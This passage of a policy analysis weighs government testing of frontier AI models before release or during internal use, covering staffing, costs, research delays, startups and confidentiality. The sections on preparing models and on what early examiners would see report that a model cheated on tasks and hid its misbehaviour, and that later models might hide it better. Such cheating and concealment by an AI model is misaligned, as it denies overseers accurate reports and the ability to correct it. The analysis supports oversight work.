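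The number of unsold models and the size of the testing team are guesses, but the records of CAISI and AISI provide two rough checks on the team's size. CAISI opened in 2023 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, or about 16 a year. If its staff spent a quarter of their time running tests, close to the share in IFP's plan for a better-funded center, each evaluation took about 20 staff-weeks. AISI had tested more than 30 models after about two years, which under the same assumption gives about 75 staff-weeks per model. That figure is probably too high because AISI had fewer people when it began. At 75 staff-weeks, starting access at internal use would cost about $13 million a year more than starting it at release.

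Limiting full tests to the most capable models would reduce the staff time needed. If only three of each developer's eight models qualified, full tests would take 360 staff-weeks. Short tests of all eight to identify those three would take another 80, for a total of 440. That is less than fully testing every release would take, but some released models would get only a short test.

Examiners can also reuse tests. IFP expects a set of tests to last many years before it needs major updates, so an agency would not have to pay for a new set each time it tested a model early. Early results don't carry over to launch, but examiners who had already tested a model would know which prompts and tools brought out its abilities. If this halved the work at release, it would cut the total for both stages from 1,560 staff-weeks to 1,260 and save more than $3 million a year.

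Computing is a smaller expense for now. AISI found that an attempt at one of its hacking tests, limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Harder tests will cost more because they use more tokens. A task that takes a human expert a week can take an agent billions of tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. At the top price in AISI's tests, an attempt using five billion tokens would cost about $6,000, and an examiner might need dozens of attempts at each checkpoint. The Institute for Security and Technology still considers expert staff a tighter constraint than computing.

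### What happens when a deadline passes

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law under which CAISI would examine the most capable models before public release. CAISI would have a fixed period to finish. If it ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. In an analysis that month, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that such a requirement binds developers only if CAISI has the capacity to keep up. Models would therefore be most likely to be released without a completed examination when the agency was busiest.

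The same problem gets worse as access starts earlier. A quarter of 29 technical staff is about seven full-time examiners, enough for 14 full examinations a year under the assumptions above. The agency would miss 11 of 25 deadlines if it had to examine every release, 26 of 40 if it had to examine every internally used model, and 146 of 160 if it had to examine every checkpoint. In the last case, developers might reasonably conclude that the duty was a formality.

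Early tests could also leave an agency too little time for later ones. If it tested models in the order they arrived, it might spend the year on snapshots that nobody outside the company would ever use, and fail to test a product with millions of customers when it launched. A law that added early tests without adding staff would need to set which tests come first.

The Institute suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic permission. An extension lets the government get its result, but the developer has to wait because the government is understaffed. More money would reduce the problem. At the $84 million a year that IFP recommends, CAISI could pay for about 163 technical staff. A quarter of them, 41 people, could run full tests both before internal use and at release, with some time to spare. If each model took 75 staff-weeks, as it apparently does at AISI, they could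 only just cover releases.

Even with the money, hiring would take time. OpenAI's blueprint would delay mandatory evaluations until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and building capacity first would also suit earlier access. An agency could start by reviewing notices and a few internal models, then add checkpoint tests once it was finishing that work on time.

### Testing alongside use or before it

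If government access runs alongside internal use, the developer's staff can use a model from the day it is ready while examiners test the same version. If the examination has to finish before internal use begins, staff wait for as long as it takes, less any head start the examiners had.

They don't stop working in the meantime, because they still have the previous model. What the company loses is the improvement. Let *e* be the length of the examination in days, *h* the examiners' head start and *g* the gain in research pace from switching to the new model. If *e* is longer than *h*, the loss, in days of research at the old pace, is

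*g* × (*e* − *h*).

If a 20-business-day examination of the invented model Heron starts when pretraining ends, *e* is 28 and *h* is 18. If Heron made research 10% faster, the company would lose one day of research over the 10-day wait.

| Arrangement | Wait per model | Research lost per model | Research lost in a year with eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination alongside internal use | None | None | None |
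| Examination first, with an 18-day head start | 10 days | 1 day | 8 days |
| Examination first, with no head start | 28 days | 2.8 days | 22 days |

A gain of 10% per model is probably generous. Eight such gains in a year would more than double the pace of research (1.1^8 = 2.14), and as of September Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. But the calculation could understate the loss for a company that relies heavily on its newest model. In the extreme case, work on a successor can't start until the new model is available. A 28-day wait would then lengthen a 120-day development cycle to 148 days, and the company would produce about 19% fewer model generations in a year.

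Agencies can also miss deadlines. Sexton warns that frontier models come out every few months, whereas regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A late result at release delays sales, but one before internal use also delays research, while competitors in countries without the rule would not have to wait.

Testing the model while the company uses it avoids the delay, but if examiners find something serious in the third week, the model may already have written a good deal of code. A short check before first use, followed by a full examination during use, would limit both the delay and this risk. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its staff for 24 hours for a review of this kind. On the assumptions above, a day's wait would set research back by a tenth of a day. That would be long enough to run automated tests and confirm that monitoring was on, but probably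 too short to find a subtle fault, so some risk would carry over into the first weeks of use.

### Preparing unfinished models

Outside testers need more than a login, and someone has to prepare what they need. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and updated its answers to METR's questionnaire about the company.

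By release, a developer has already done much of the work needed to prepare a model for examination, for its own tests and customers. Before then, its engineers might have to train a checkpoint to follow instructions solely so that examiners could use it, keep it running on chips they wanted for something else, and explain faults they already planned to fix. Suppose each full examination takes the developer's staff 10 engineer-weeks. Examining five releases a year would take 50 engineer-weeks, and examining eight internally used models would take 80, or just under two full-time engineers. Examining 32 checkpoints would take about seven engineers. A large developer could provide seven, though the people who understand a training run best are the hardest to spare.

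This effort won't always produce a clear answer, even with a finished model. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. An examiner testing a half-trained model could face the same difficulty with less help, because the developer's staff would not know the model well yet.

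### Smaller and open-weight developers

The Institute for Security and Technology compares audits and evaluations before release to a "tollbooth" for startups trying to enter the frontier tier. If access started during training, a startup would face these checks before it had anything to sell. Four full checkpoint tests of its only model would take 40 engineer-weeks, nearly a year of one person's work, which is tolerable for a company with 60 engineers. A mandatory wait could hurt far more. A startup that rented 10,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would pay $13.4 million during a 28-day wait, and unlike a large company, it might have no other project to run on them.

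Requiring notice without testing removes almost all of this burden. Officials could then ask for access only if the model looked likely to approach the most capable ones. They would still miss a startup model that turned out more capable than planned, unless they also asked for a short test at the end of pretraining. The government could instead pay for the startup's extra work, but that would only move the cost to taxpayers.

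Developers that publish their models' weights have few secrets to protect in a finished model, because anyone will soon be able to download it. A few nonprofit projects already publish checkpoints as they train, which examiners could test without requesting access. But other open-weight developers keep their data and methods private, so early access would expose as much of their research as it would a closed company's.

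The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in 2024 that California's SB 1047, which required a way to shut models down, would discourage people from building on open models and damage academic research. The bill's final text limited the requirement to copies that the developer controlled. Li's argument applies less to mandatory government access, which doesn't require developers to keep control of a model after publishing it. Her concern about academic research would still apply if the law made an academic group with a large computing grant wait weeks before its own members could use a model.

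### What early examiners would see

A company that submits a model shortly before launch reveals something that competitors will be able to query within weeks. Examiners who arrive during training could learn which methods the company has tried and abandoned, and a competitor with that information could save months of computing. Examiners might also see plans for products that the company later cancels, and internal messages in which staff speculate about faults or criticize their managers.

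Release testing already goes somewhat beyond the product. While evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also learned about incidents during OpenAI's internal use of the model. METR's four-company study went further and included nonpublic information about trends in each company's pace of progress.

Some of the value of early access depends on this intrusion. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing its misbehavior, so the company would probably notice something worse. A later model might misbehave less or have learned to hide it better. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which, because that "requires deep access to internal systems".

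Secrets can also leak when government testers move to a competitor. The Institute for Security and Technology expects a competent government tester to recruit from the frontier laboratories, because the expertise hardly exists elsewhere, and some of those recruits will go back. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An examiner who leaves for a competitor soon after a release review knows about a product that is already on sale, while one who leaves after watching a training run knows what the competitor should try next. Cooling-off periods reduce the risk but also make the government's jobs harder to fill.

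Early access also raises the risk that an administration will use what examiners learn against a company. Officials would know about its unreleased models and internal arguments, and could act against the company before the public knew enough to defend it.

### Objections to duties before release

President Biden's 2023 reporting rule gave officials no right to test a model, but allies of Donald Trump still argued that it was onerous and in effect forced companies to disclose trade secrets. At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, warned that the requirements could scare off innovators.

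Anthropic raised a different objection in a 2024 letter about SB 1047. It asked California to narrow the state's power to enforce safety rules before any harm had occurred, and to rely more on making companies liable afterward. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe methods. Anthropic has since called for government power to block risky training, so the letter is not a reliable guide to its current position. The argument still counts against detailed rules on how to train a model, but it counts less against letting officials examine one, which might help the science mature.

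In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI objects mainly to delay. It asks that evaluations not "disincentivize the beneficial process of iterative deployment", meaning frequent releases that the company improves as it learns from users, and it would not let CAISI block a launch. But it accepts that tests triggered by release may not show governments enough, and proposes that certified outside assessors periodically examine companies' "highly capable internal deployments", their security and their monitoring. OpenAI therefore supports outside scrutiny of internal use, provided that private organizations carry it out and companies don't have to wait for permission.

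Requiring notice but not testing answers OpenAI's concern about delay and much of the concern about secrecy, because the government learns little more than that a large run is coming. It doesn't fully answer Mace's objection, since the 2023 rule was also mostly a demand for information. A notice limited to the run's size, its dates and the developer's security arrangements would reveal less than that rule did.

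Testing on the developer's premises reduces the risk of theft, because no second copy of the weights exists, and it could spare the government a large expense. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that setting up an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing would cost $155 million to $275 million, before annual running costs. Part of this cost would shift to the developer, however, which has to provide rooms, chips and staff. Officials may also want to test a model with classified questions about weapons, which they can't enter on a company's ordinary servers.

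Existing research centers could take on some of that classified work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded centers check the government's classified tests of hacking ability, noting that they already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department. It acknowledges that another assessor would add time and expense. With early access, another assessor would also mean that more people knew about unreleased models.

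Confidentiality duties make leaks to competitors less likely, but they also limit what the public learns. Companies in METR's four-company study could redact or anonymize their nonpublic information, and could have withdrawn without any announcement. METR acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on nonpublic information, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review. A legal duty to give access would remove the option to withdraw, and an official reviewer could decide disputes about redactions.

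Confidentiality also doesn't stop the government from misusing what it learns. To prevent that, Congress would need to bar officials from passing the information to people who handle procurement, export controls or unrelated investigations, and penalize those who did. This would reduce the intrusion itself, but it would also keep examiners from giving criminal investigators evidence of a crime unrelated to AI safety, so the law would probably need an exception controlled by a judge.

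Access could also be limited by giving examiners the models' logs routinely, but employees' messages only after an incident or for a specific reason. Logs contain most of what agents did, and reading them is less likely to make staff afraid to criticize their company in writing. Under this limit, an examiner at OpenAI could have read the note an agent left on May 12, but not the leaders' messages about the July 5 security incident until someone recognized that it was serious enough to justify asking for them.
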